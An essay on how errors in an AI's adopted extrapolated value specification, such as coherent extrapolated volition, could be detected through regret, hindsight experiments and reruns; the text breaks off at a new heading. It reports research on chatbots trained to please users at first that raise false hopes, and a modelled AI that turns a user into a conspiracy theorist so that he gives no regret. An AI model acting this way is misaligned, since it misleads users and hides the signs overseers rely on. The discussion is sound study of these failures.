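# Detecting errors in an extrapolated value specification after adoption

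## What an extrapolated value specification is, and what could be wrong with it

An extrapolated value specification defines an AI system's target as what certain people would want after a stated process of improvement, such as learning more or thinking for longer. The system estimates what they would then want and acts on the estimate, rather than carrying out their present requests or following a list of principles from its designers. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first goal for a machine far more intelligent than its builders.

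Designers choose an extrapolated specification because they distrust their own values and hope that better-informed judgments will override them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a wiki about AI alignment, illustrates the problem with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and programmed their ideals into it, they would have made glorious death in combat a purpose for everyone who came after them. People today may hold equally bad views without being able to see it.

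The specification could still be wrong. After adoption, when a system has started acting on the specification, someone would have to notice the mistake while the system was already changing the world to fit the specification. Whether anyone could notice it depends on the kind of mistake.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses wrongly and asks a friend for box A, but the friend knows that the diamond is in B. Handing over A would satisfy the request without helping Fred, and Yudkowsky gives several accounts of why. Fred would be disappointed on opening A. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because of his guess. He would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense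 in which Fred already wants B. Extrapolation is the step from what Fred asks for to what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

The accounts agree about Fred but can differ in other cases. People are sometimes content with an outcome they would have refused with full knowledge, and they sometimes regret a choice that was right. So a person's later regret and what they would choose with better information are separate kinds of evidence about what they want.

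It is harder to say what Fred would want the code of an advanced AI to look like if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Giving him one missing fact is no longer enough. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and versions of Fred who lived through those years differently would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Fred's present wishes still give some guidance, though. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with them.

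An extrapolation procedure is a rule for getting from facts about Fred to a statement of what he would want. Yudkowsky calls it "the dynamic" and describes its core as "something complicated". A run is one execution of the procedure with one choice of settings and inputs. Calling a process an extrapolation procedure doesn't guarantee that it finds what Fred would want. Yudkowsky notes that someone could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

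### The formula

CEV extends the idea from Fred to humanity. Yudkowsky wrote the formula "in poetic terms" and then glossed it clause by clause. It begins with the ways in which people are to improve:

- "knew more": Fred, told where the diamond is, asks for box B.
- "thought faster": someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and after another week of thought would prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky lets the clause cover thinking better as well as faster.
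- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In truth Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would repudiate the decision, so killing Steve is no part of his volition.
- "had grown up farther together": the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another, since nobody's views develop in a padded cell.

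The remaining clauses concern how to combine the results, and who decides on the method:

- "converges rather than diverges": where humanity's course turns on decisions that people have not yet made, the system leaves the options open.
- "cohere rather than interfere": strength and clarity count along with numbers, so a minor, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.
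- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires count that their owner would want to count.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite itself, or give way to something else.

In Arbital's summary, the AI works out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does and considered all the arguments, and knew and controlled themselves better. The AI then acts to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. The summary leaves out the clause about growing up together, so the two descriptions of the proposal specify different procedures, and a programmer would have to pick one.

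Yudkowsky also defined three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Your wish has spread if the best anyone can predict is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is how far the extrapolated wishes contradict one another, as when you would not want a banana if given one but would complain if denied one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. Yudkowsky classes the verdict on killing Steve as medium distance, where a person needs long education and argument before the answer looks obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible.

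He first meant these quantities to govern how boldly the system acts. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a fair reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling people's lives with cheesecake. In the same essay, he then made this rule optional because he worried that it would make the starting procedure too hard to revise. He also wanted a system early in its development to stop, or call a programmer, when spread and muddle were too high.

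None of the three is a measure of error. An extrapolated wish can be predictable, consistent and easy to explain while resting on a false belief about which box holds the diamond. Great distance isn't a reliable sign of error either, because a person would find both a profound discovery and nonsense incomprehensible.

### Four places where an error can sit

An error can be in the facts about people that the procedure uses, in its settings, in its implementation, or in how the terms are interpreted.

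The procedure starts from knowledge of actual people, which Yudkowsky imagined as anything from a complete readout of a brain state to an approximate model of a mind. If the model is false, the result will be too, even if the rest of the procedure is sound. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, so designers may have to forbid that much detail for ethical reasons. Yudkowsky worried that this ban would systematically bias the extrapolation, possibly including its answer to what counts as a sentient simulation.

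Settings include how far to extrapolate, in what order to apply the improvements, whose wishes to include and how to weigh them against each other. A 2023 note on Arbital's page, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, describes a flawed setting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed settling conflicts between ethical views by bargaining, as in a parliament. If the talks failed, each party would get a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this fallback gives malicious parties too much bargaining power. Suppose 1% of people prefer hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the fallback is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand the whole future in exchange for not insisting on the fallback. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled the fallback out, and added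 that anyone who might fail to see the point, possibly himself included, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Running the specification faithfully would not have exposed the flaw, which a person found by thinking about the rule.

An implementation error occurs when a program does not compute the procedure its designers specified. In Arbital's example, a group of Greeks trying to be virtuous write a CEV program and refuse to look at its output before launch, so as not to be tempted to change it. The program behaves unexpectedly, and their world becomes paperclips. Yudkowsky separately considers a procedure that "works as designed, but not as planned", where the program computes what the designers specified and harms people anyway. In that case the fault is in the settings or the terms, and debugging would not find it.

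Arbital's page acknowledges that even the terms "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. For example, knowing more about war could mean having read the casualty tables or having served in one. Either interpretation is defensible, and they produce different improved people with different wishes. Arbital tentatively proposes an AI that first learns what its makers mean by their instructions and then runs CEV on that basis. This may be the best available remedy, but it leaves the interpretation to another learned system, which can also get it wrong.

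Engineers can check the facts by comparing the data with the people it describes, and the implementation by comparing the program with its specification. It is much less clear what they would compare the settings and terms with.

### Two readings of the output

If the facts are true, the program is faithful, and the settings and terms are exactly as the designers intended, could the output still be wrong?

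On the *constitutive reading*, the procedure's output cannot be wrong, because it is the right answer by definition. On the *evidential reading*, the output is evidence about a right answer that exists independently of it, and even properly gathered evidence can mislead.

The political philosopher John Rawls drew a parallel distinction about justice. In pure procedural justice, as in a lottery, there is no independent standard for the right result, so any outcome is fair if the players follow a fair procedure. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. It has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no feasible set of rules is sure to meet it. A court can do everything properly and still convict an innocent man. Extrapolation resembles the lottery on the constitutive reading and the trial on the evidential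 reading.

A system's output can be wrong even if the system acts on it without appeal. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about scorers in games. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recounts his view that, for the purposes of a game, the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scorer also has a duty to apply a scoring rule as well as he can, so anyone who knows the rule has grounds to criticise a ruling that stands. Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which there is no rule to apply and the scorer's choice alone settles the score. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges make some law at the margins of rules, where precedent leaves matters open, but denied that this turned all of judging into scorer's discretion.

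The same reading need not apply to every question. When an extrapolation yields no agreement on pizza toppings, Arbital advises leaving toppings alone, and it would be odd to insist on a hidden correct topping. But if the algorithm found no coherent wish among people to avoid death at the hands of a paperclip-making machine, Arbital's page would call that result suspicious and suggest that the designers had construed volition in a silly way. This reasoning is evidential because it uses a belief about the right answer to judge the procedure.

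Yudkowsky's essay contains both readings. In one passage he takes the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and proposes to "call it the right answer". In another he writes, "A CEV has no moral authority", and allows that the extrapolation of humankind may turn out wrong or that a different starting procedure might have worked out differently. The passages are consistent if we separate an ideal extrapolation from a machine's estimate of it. He describes the computation as approximating an idealised result, so he could say that rightness consists in that result and that the machine's output is fallible evidence about it. The evidential reading therefore requires only that something other than the actual output determines the right answer, not that moral facts are written into the universe.

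What counts as an error on each reading is easiest to see side by side.

| Where the fault sits | Constitutive reading | Evidential reading |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people | An error: the output is not what the procedure yields for the real people | An error, though the output may be right by luck |
| Implementation | An error: the program ran some other procedure | The same |
| Settings | An error only if they differ from those the designers chose | An error if they lead away from the right answer |
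| Reading of terms | An error only if the terms had a definite meaning and the program departs from it | An error if the reading leads away from the right answer |
| Nowhere | The output is right by definition | The output may still be wrong |

Even on the constitutive reading, then, much can go wrong. The procedure may not be carried out properly, just as Rawls's lottery is fair only if the players follow the rules and nobody rigs the wheel. People may also reject the procedure, since the fact that its output is right by definition gives them no reason to choose it over a rival. Yudkowsky seems to recognize this. He considers that different starting definitions might settle into different end states, each best by its own criterion, and responds "okay. Whatever." In the next sentence, he adds the condition that people end up in "a Nice Place to Live", which is a standard from outside the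 procedure.

### Why improve people's wishes at all?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) posed a puzzle that bears on the choice between the readings. He asked why theories that ground value in people's responses appeal to their responses under improved conditions. The natural reason to improve the conditions of a measurement is to make it more accurate about something independent of it. You keep your watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on your watch, and a good battery helps the watch track it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a dying battery would be no defect, since the watch would always be correct.

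If Fred's responses determine what is good for him, why count the responses he would have with more knowledge rather than the ones he has? The evidential reader can easily answer that knowledge makes his responses a better guide to what is good for him, but the constitutive reader needs a different answer.

For the boxes, such an answer exists. Fred already wants the diamond, and knowing where it is helps him get it. The answer does not cover the rest of the formula. Making Fred kinder, or letting him grow up for decades in other company, changes his wants, and saying that this serves the wants he started with begs the question. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" would let Fred's own wishes license the changes, but it is unclear whether the formula means his present wishes, which may be ignorant, or his improved wishes, which presuppose the improvement. Yudkowsky saw this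 circularity. His solution is to start with today's Fred, ask what definition of wisdom he would choose if he knew more, put the same question to the wiser Fred that results, and repeat until the answers stop changing. This removes the circularity, but several different stopping points may be stable, and stability gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The constitutive reader can draw some support from an analogy with colour. Even if being red is just looking red to people, everyone discounts how things look under a yellow street lamp, so privileging some conditions does not by itself commit anyone to a truth independent of our responses. Enoch was not persuaded by defences of idealization from philosophers who make normative truths depend on our responses. After David Sobel replied to him, he pressed the challenge again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observing that these philosophers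 rarely let all our actual responses count.

The usual argument for extrapolating is that people make mistakes and better conditions would correct them. The puzzle shows that this argument assumes the evidential reading, so designers who adopt a specification for that reason are not justified in treating its output as beyond error. The puzzle does not prove that independent moral truths exist, because someone can always say that they just prefer improved wishes.

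### Signals, misses and false alarms

An *error signal* is an observation that is more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is right. A *miss* is an error that produces no signal, and a *false alarm* is a signal without an error. What counts as "wrong" depends on the reading. On the constitutive reading, an uproar among the people affected could at most be evidence of bad data, faulty code or some other departure from the procedure the designers specified.

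Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that widespread protest would occur in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. The miss rate is then 40% and the false-alarm rate 20%. Protest raises the probability of error from 10% to 25% (0.06 out of 0.24), so it is real evidence of error, but three in four alarms are still false. The absence of widespread protest lowers the probability to about 5%, which is reassuring but far from conclusive.

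Arbital's Greeks illustrate both failures. In one version, they never look at their program's output, so nothing warns them of the error before it is too late, and they get paperclips. In another, they look and recoil from a future without glorious deaths in combat. Their horror is sincere, but by modern standards it is a false alarm. Trying again and again until nothing looks amiss is also risky, because it selects for specifications whose errors go unnoticed. According to the page, an attempt that finally passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

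### The grief case

An adopted specification might imply that people would want grief removed by treatment unless they refuse it. A system acting on it would treat bereaved people by default, and anyone who wished to mourn would have to say so. Nobody would know whether this was an error or a correct insight into what people would want.

It might be an insight. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolation partly to find practices that seem as normal now as slavery once did and that people would come to regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Leaving bereaved people to suffer for months when a remedy exists could be another. But many people regard grief as part of having loved someone, and would say that the treatment takes away something they value along with the pain.

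A fault could be in any of the four places. The data on mourners may have come mostly from clinics, where people go when grief has become unbearable. The settings may have extrapolated people so far that loss no longer means to them what it means to anyone living. A programming error may have caused silence to be counted as agreement. Or the system may have interpreted "knew more" as knowing what grief does to sleep, health and work, and left out what people learn by mourning. The announcement would be the same with any of these faults as with a sound extrapolation. Spread and muddle could also be low in every case, if the extrapolated people were nearly unanimous and perfectly consistent.

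Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which a design extrapolates each person's wishes separately. It might carry infants off the path to becoming recognisably human, because an infant's own mind contains no wish to follow that path. He imagines a Last Judge, someone appointed to look at the outcome before launch, who finds "weeping and bereft parents" on one side and learned justifications on the other. He does not expect this to happen, but admits that if he answered ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

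The parents at least weep, but in the grief case the treatment removes the reaction that might have alerted an observer to a problem. Widows' later reports that they are content are weak evidence that the treatment was good for them, because removing their grief would leave them content whether or not they had lost something by it.

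## Regret among the people affected

When Fred opens box A and finds it empty, his disappointment is a sign that giving him A was a mistake. After adoption, people could look for the same sign by asking those affected by the system's choices whether they wish it had chosen differently. Their answers are *reported regret*. An extrapolation procedure can also forecast how people would look back on a choice before anyone has made it. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on this *predicted regret*.

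### Regret that the extrapolation predicts

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to guard against what he called "Singularity Regret", in which humankind wishes forever that the programmers of the first superintelligence had chosen otherwise. CEV would predict people's future moral revulsion and act on it early: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

The search has to forecast how Fred would look back on each box, because someone with muddled wishes would complain either way. Yudkowsky treats moral regret similarly. He suspects that if people could routinely edit their own characters, we would see Fred's horror at having wanted to kill Steve as no different from his disappointment over the box.

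Yudkowsky proposes an optional rule that lets an uncertain wish veto an act more easily than demand one. In the grief case, this rule favours caution. A moderate forecast of regret should be enough to stop automatic treatment, so a system following the rule that treats people by default must have forecast very little regret.

A forecast of regret may mislead because it depends on which future self looks back. A widow who has had the treatment will probably be calm about it, while one who knows just as much about grief but has not had the treatment might object strongly. Yudkowsky refers to "tomorrow's selves" without specifying which of them counts. He did notice that CEV predicts what people will value, even though its own output is one of the main forces shaping those values. He was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid infinite recursion.

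Reported regret can test the system's forecasts of regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system predicts that 2% of treated widows will regret the treatment, and an honest survey finds 20%. Either its model of widows is wrong or the program is not computing what its designers specified. Both would be errors even on the constitutive reading, which gives the widows' regret no authority of its own. A survey that also found 2% would be much weaker evidence that the treatment was right, because a system that accurately modeled how the treatment dulls objections would predict few of them even if the treatment were wrong.

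### What a report of regret measures

A surveyor should ask a widow whether she would rather have mourned, not whether she is content. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses "regret" for a preference, all things considered, against what one did. Someone can recognize that a choice had a bad side without regretting it in this sense, because they may still think it was right on the whole. Being glad, in her sense, is a preference for what happened over what would have happened otherwise, and a person can have it without feeling happy.

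The answer still depends on the alternative she has in mind. She may prefer the treatment to two years of misery and still wish the system had asked her first, waited until after the funeral, or cured only her insomnia. If the specification's error is making treatment the default, asking her to compare treatment with no treatment will not reveal it.

The survey results also depend on who answers. Widows who refused the treatment already valued mourning, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how the treated widows would have felt without it. A better comparison would be between bereaved people randomly chosen to be offered treatment immediately and others offered it a year later. The surveyor should also ask the widow's children and the friends who would otherwise have mourned with her.

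People also need to know what they are judging. Fred would not regret box A if he never opened it. A widow may not know what other people learned by mourning, or why the system thought she would want to avoid it. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV which argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they should work out their own philosophies. That may be a good reason for the system to stay silent, but its silence would leave the people who report regret poorly informed about the choice.

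Regret also changes with time. In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people tend to regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. A widow who received the treatment by default failed to act, because she did not refuse it. If the pattern holds for defaults, her regret may take years to appear, and a survey after six months would be too early.

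A long delay before asking people about regret also distorts their answers, because people care less about pain once it is over. Harman takes an example of this attitude from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You wake on Sunday and can't remember whether you had a very painful operation on Saturday or are about to have a less painful one. You would hope you had Saturday's, since it would be over, though on Thursday you would have chosen Sunday's. Harman thinks both attitudes can be reasonable. So a widow who mourned for a year without treatment, and says ten years later that she doesn't mind, may only be discounting pain that is behind her.

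The regret that matters here is reflective, meaning that the person still has the same preference after learning what both the treatment and the mourning involve, and gives the same answer on another day and in another mood. A pang on a wedding anniversary is not enough by itself. Few surveys would check both conditions, but without doing so a surveyor cannot tell a considered objection from a passing mood.

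### An experiment on hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people's first impressions of a chatbot's advice differ from their judgment once they know the outcome. Training on human feedback usually rewards a chatbot for answers that people rate highly before they find out where the advice leads. Liang, Hu and colleagues suspected that this teaches the chatbot to raise false hopes. They trained one version of a language model on ratings given at the end of a shopping conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A larger language model played the customers and judges during training.

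Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people. The participants saw products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and they rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret. They scored each decision −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the cheapest scoring 1.

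| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Liang and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained using a simulated look back. Buyers liked the two almost equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with the quality of the decision, and product returns revealed a problem that buyers' initial satisfaction had not. The result also gives some support to predicted regret, because the simulated look back during training reduced the regret that real people later felt.

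However, the conditions were about as favourable to regret as they could be. The experimenters had assigned the requirement, so everyone could tell whether a purchase was a mistake, whereas widows have no assigned requirement to check the treatment against. Participants also learned the truth within the same session, and a short conversation about televisions was unlikely to change what they cared about.

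The design also could not detect errors that led people to buy nothing, because those people received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good television, that person never found out and had nothing to regret. After adoption, any policy that prevents people from having an experience is likely to have the same problem, because they do not learn what they missed.

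### Preferences that adapt

The analysis behind the shopping experiment assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed. Outside the laboratory, people often come to like what they cannot escape. A widow who can't get her grief back, for example, may decide that grief was never worth having. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The standard illustration is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, which gave the social theorist Jon Elster the title of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*.

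The label "adaptive" is easy to apply unfairly. Harman mentions that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are like the fox. Calling their preference adaptive assumes that being deaf makes their lives worse, which is the point in dispute. Dismissing the widows' contentment as adaptation likewise assumes that they lost something valuable when they lost their grief.

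One partial remedy is to make the outcome reversible and watch what people do. In the shopping experiment, the buyer could return the product. If treated widows could have their grief restored and almost none of them asked for it, sour grapes would be a less likely explanation, since they could have what they said they didn't want. But the treatment may have removed their wish to go back along with the grief, in which case we would learn nothing from the offer.

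### Preferences that the system shapes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. The person being helped can be in different states of mind, each with its own reward function, whereas the usual model of an AI system's choices scores every outcome with a single reward function. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, so the same event can get a low score from the person as he was and a high score from the person he has become.

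In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state of mind, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would never have wanted this, even for a future in which he was a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob always wants it, so a survey of him after the conversion would find no regret.

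Judging everything by the person's final state of mind makes matters worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that the earlier Bob's objection then counts for nothing, and converting him is the best policy even if the system plans only one step ahead. They describe the result as "carte blanche" for influence. The standard is attractive because people usually understand their lives better in retrospect, and asking them afterwards whether they regret an outcome applies the same standard. Training on hindsight, as in the shopping experiment, removes the incentive to mislead people about a product, but it would not remove an incentive to change what they want from one.

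A system could produce low regret as a side effect without aiming at it, as the grief treatment might. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of treated widows would report regret if the treatment were right for them and 6% if it were wrong. If the specification had a 10% chance of being wrong, one widow's report of regret would raise that chance only to about 12% (0.006 out of 0.051). Her report would be sincere and reflective but would provide almost no evidence about whether the specification was wrong.

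Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing people if their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing. For the widows, this suggests keeping a region where the system does not treat grief and following how attitudes to mourning change there. There would be no such region if the specification applied to everyone from the start. Attitudes recorded before adoption are a poor substitute, because preferences would have kept changing without the system. Yudkowsky imagines people from 1800 looking at the America of 2000, some of them horrified by interracial marriage, and is certain that something in a good future would horrify us too.

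Even a perfect comparison would only show that the system had changed people, and changing people can be good. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the influence look desirable. A teacher, for example, can turn a student who dislikes the lessons into someone who is glad of them. Carroll and colleagues do not think any formula settles which changes are legitimate. They suggest a cautious rule under which a system acts only if the person would prefer the action to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. For Bob, every option except leaving him alone fails this test, including conversion. Grief treatment would have to satisfy the widow before it, the widow after it, and the widow who had mourned without it. This rule may be too strict for choosing policies, but considering all three views would catch objections that a survey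 of treated widows can't.

Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system already knows how people's preferences would change. This strengthens their main point, since the difficulty remains even with complete knowledge.

### Being glad of the worse choice

A person's gladness can mislead even when nobody has manipulated her. Harman starts from ordinary reasoning that seems sound. If she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad of it tomorrow, so she should work. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who reasons that she should have a baby now because she will love the child and be glad she had it. The girl's prediction is true, but her conclusion is wrong, since she would do much better to wait.

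Harman denies that the young mother's love distorts her judgment. The mother may see clearly that waiting would have been better overall and still reasonably prefer the life with the child she has. Harman makes the same argument about parents who are glad they did not cure their deaf baby. She assumes that a cure would have been better, which she acknowledges is controversial.

Judging the original choice by later gladness requires something like the principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, under which you should now prefer whatever you can reasonably expect to prefer later, when you will be at least as well placed to know and evaluate. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But reasonable preferences do change, partly because we come to love different people. A fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a child does not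 yet love that child, so she does not yet have the reason to be glad that she would have as its mother.

The inference still fails if we ask what the girl would think had she waited, because she would then have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that too. Harman holds that having a baby at fourteen is still a bad decision, so being glad either way doesn't show that neither choice can be wrong. A surveyor can't go by the strength of the feeling either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She will be passionately glad if she has the child and only mildly glad if she doesn't, because people feel love more strongly than they feel satisfaction at a prudent choice.

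Harman still thinks later gladness is usually evidence of a good choice, but not when it is unreasonable, is based on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. At least two of these exceptions could apply to a treated widow. Suppose she remarries within a year and has a daughter. She is glad of how things went, and reasonably so, because she would not have had this child if she had mourned for three years. She may also find it hard to imagine herself as the woman who would have spent those years grieving.

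These cases weaken gladness as evidence more than they weaken regret. Regret would mislead in the same way only if someone formed a reasonable aversion that made her wish she had not taken the better option. Harman considers whether torture could produce such an aversion and finds no convincing case, but she leaves the question open. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit that might be one. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would then hate it. If the poet's life is what he most deeply wants, his later regret could be a false alarm. If such cases are rare, attachments will produce more misses than false alarms, and widespread regret should worry an observer more than widespread gladness reassures her. That is a reason to keep Yudkowsky's optional rule about vetoes.

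Some people would say that Harman's distinction between a good choice and a choice one is glad of makes no sense. She notes that if a life goes well just insofar as it satisfies the person's desires, then having satisfied desires afterwards helps make the choice right. On that view, the widow's gladness is part of what makes the treatment good for her, but Bob's satisfaction would also count in favour of having converted him.

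### People who cannot compare, and people who cannot answer

Regret involves a comparison that sometimes nobody can make. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences are transformative, meaning that a person can't know what they are like before having them. Her main example was having a child, which she concluded one cannot choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each option would turn out. Mourning a husband may be similar. A widow treated so that she does not grieve and a widow who mourned can both honestly say they have no regrets, but each knows only one of the two experiences.

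A woman who has been widowed twice, once before the treatment existed and once after, comes closest to knowing grief both with and without it. There would be few such women, and they would have lost different husbands at different ages. Everyone else would have to rely on testimony. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that this can be enough. She doubts that parenthood is beyond imagining, but thinks that even if it were, a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, since they may take their gladness that their children exist as a sign that having them was the better choice. The widow with a young daughter would be unreliable about grief treatment for the same reason.

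The daughter's case is an example of Parfit's non-identity problem. If her mother had mourned for three years, the daughter would never have been born. So she can't complain that the treatment made things worse for her, even if it made things worse overall. Every large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations under the specification, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it, so asking whether they regret it would be a little like asking the daughter whether she wishes her mother had grieved.

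Some of those affected can't say whether a policy was a mistake. Animals can show fear or avoid something, but they have no view on the policy. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would begin with the human beings alive at the time and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. People who do not exist yet cannot object before the system makes the choices that affect them. The dead cannot object either, although the widow's husband may have hoped that she would miss him. She would normally speak up for him, but the treatment would have taken away much of her reason to do so.

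## Disagreement between runs of the extrapolation

The widow's daughter can't sensibly say whether treating her mother's grief was a mistake, and the husband is dead. An observer could instead look for errors by running the extrapolation again with different settings and comparing the answers. Suppose the system treats bereaved people by default because one run concluded that they would want this. If a run with slightly different settings concludes that they would want to be left alone, at least one of the runs may be mistaken. The observer can learn this without relying on people whom the treatment has changed.

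### Choosing what to vary

Yudkowsky's formula leaves several choices to the designers. They have to decide how much knowledge to add, which could be a summary of the medical evidence on grief or everything anyone has recorded about it. They also decide whether the extrapolated widow reflects for a week or for fifty years, and whether she hears first from doctors or from people who have mourned. Finally, they choose whose wishes count, perhaps only those of the bereaved or those of every living adult, and how to combine them into a policy.

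Changing only the rule for combining wishes can change the policy. Suppose that 40% of extrapolated people want treatment to start at once, 35% want it to start after a year, and 25% want no default treatment. Under a rule that picks the most popular option, treatment starts at once. Under a rule that compares the options in pairs, treatment starts after a year, since 60% prefer that to immediate treatment and 75% prefer it to none (assuming that people at either extreme would rather have the compromise than the opposite extreme). If a quarter of the population can veto an intervention, the system treats nobody by default. A single run would produce one of these policies without showing that another rule would have led to a different one.

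The test should include only settings that the designers could defend. Ten minutes and ten years of reflection may well lead to different wishes, and that difference is little evidence that the ten-year run is wrong. The designers should also write down the settings before they see any output, because anyone who knows the outputs can pick settings to suit the answer they want. Yudkowsky imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are honestly trying not to ruin the future. Since only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would advise him to extrapolate people a middling distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to accept Islam.

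Varying one setting at a time requires fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss interactions between settings. For instance, the order of the arguments might matter only when people reflect briefly. Five settings with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and repeating each ten times would take 2,430 runs.

After adoption, the system also starts to change the people whose wishes it extrapolates. The reruns may agree only because the treatment has made widows alike, if they use fresh data on widows who have had it. To avoid this, reruns would need records of people from before adoption, kept where the system can't revise them. Those records would slowly go out of date, but the system could not have caused a growing consensus among runs that used them.

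### Chance and the effect of a setting

Two runs with identical settings can also disagree. A procedure may use random numbers, for example to choose which people an extrapolated widow talks to during her years of reflection. An observer who compares one run at each of two settings can't tell whether a difference comes from the settings or from the random numbers.

The remedy is to run each setting several times. Suppose the output is the number of months the system should wait after a death before treating someone by default. Three runs in which the widow hears from doctors first give 1, 2 and 3 months, and three in which she hears from mourners first give 7, 8 and 9. The overall average is 5, and the average squared distance from it is about 9.67. Of this, 0.67 comes from variation among runs with the same order and 9 from the difference between the two orders, so the order of the arguments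 accounts for about 93% of the variation.

If the results had been 1, 5 and 9 with doctors first and 2, 5 and 8 with mourners first, both averages would have been 5 and the order would have explained none of the variation. In practice, three repeats are too few. The average of three independent draws still has a third of the variance of a single draw, so the averages for two settings can differ by chance even when the choice of setting has no effect.

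Runs that look independent may also agree for trivial reasons. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that patterns in a language model's mistakes that looked like gaps in its knowledge came partly from a pipeline that fed the same random numbers to every question. Across models, the largest part came from a preference for certain answer letters, and little remained once the researchers rotated the options. An extrapolation could easily have similar faults. If every run lists "treat by default" as option A, agreement between runs may reflect a preference for option A. Each run needs its own random numbers, and the order of the options should change from run to run.

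Averaging repeated runs removes only the noise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its guesses varied independently around its own average, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Averaging many guesses cancels that variation but leaves the gap between the model's average and the truth. That gap was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.827 between the average errors of any two models, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to questions with extreme answers.

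### What disagreement proves

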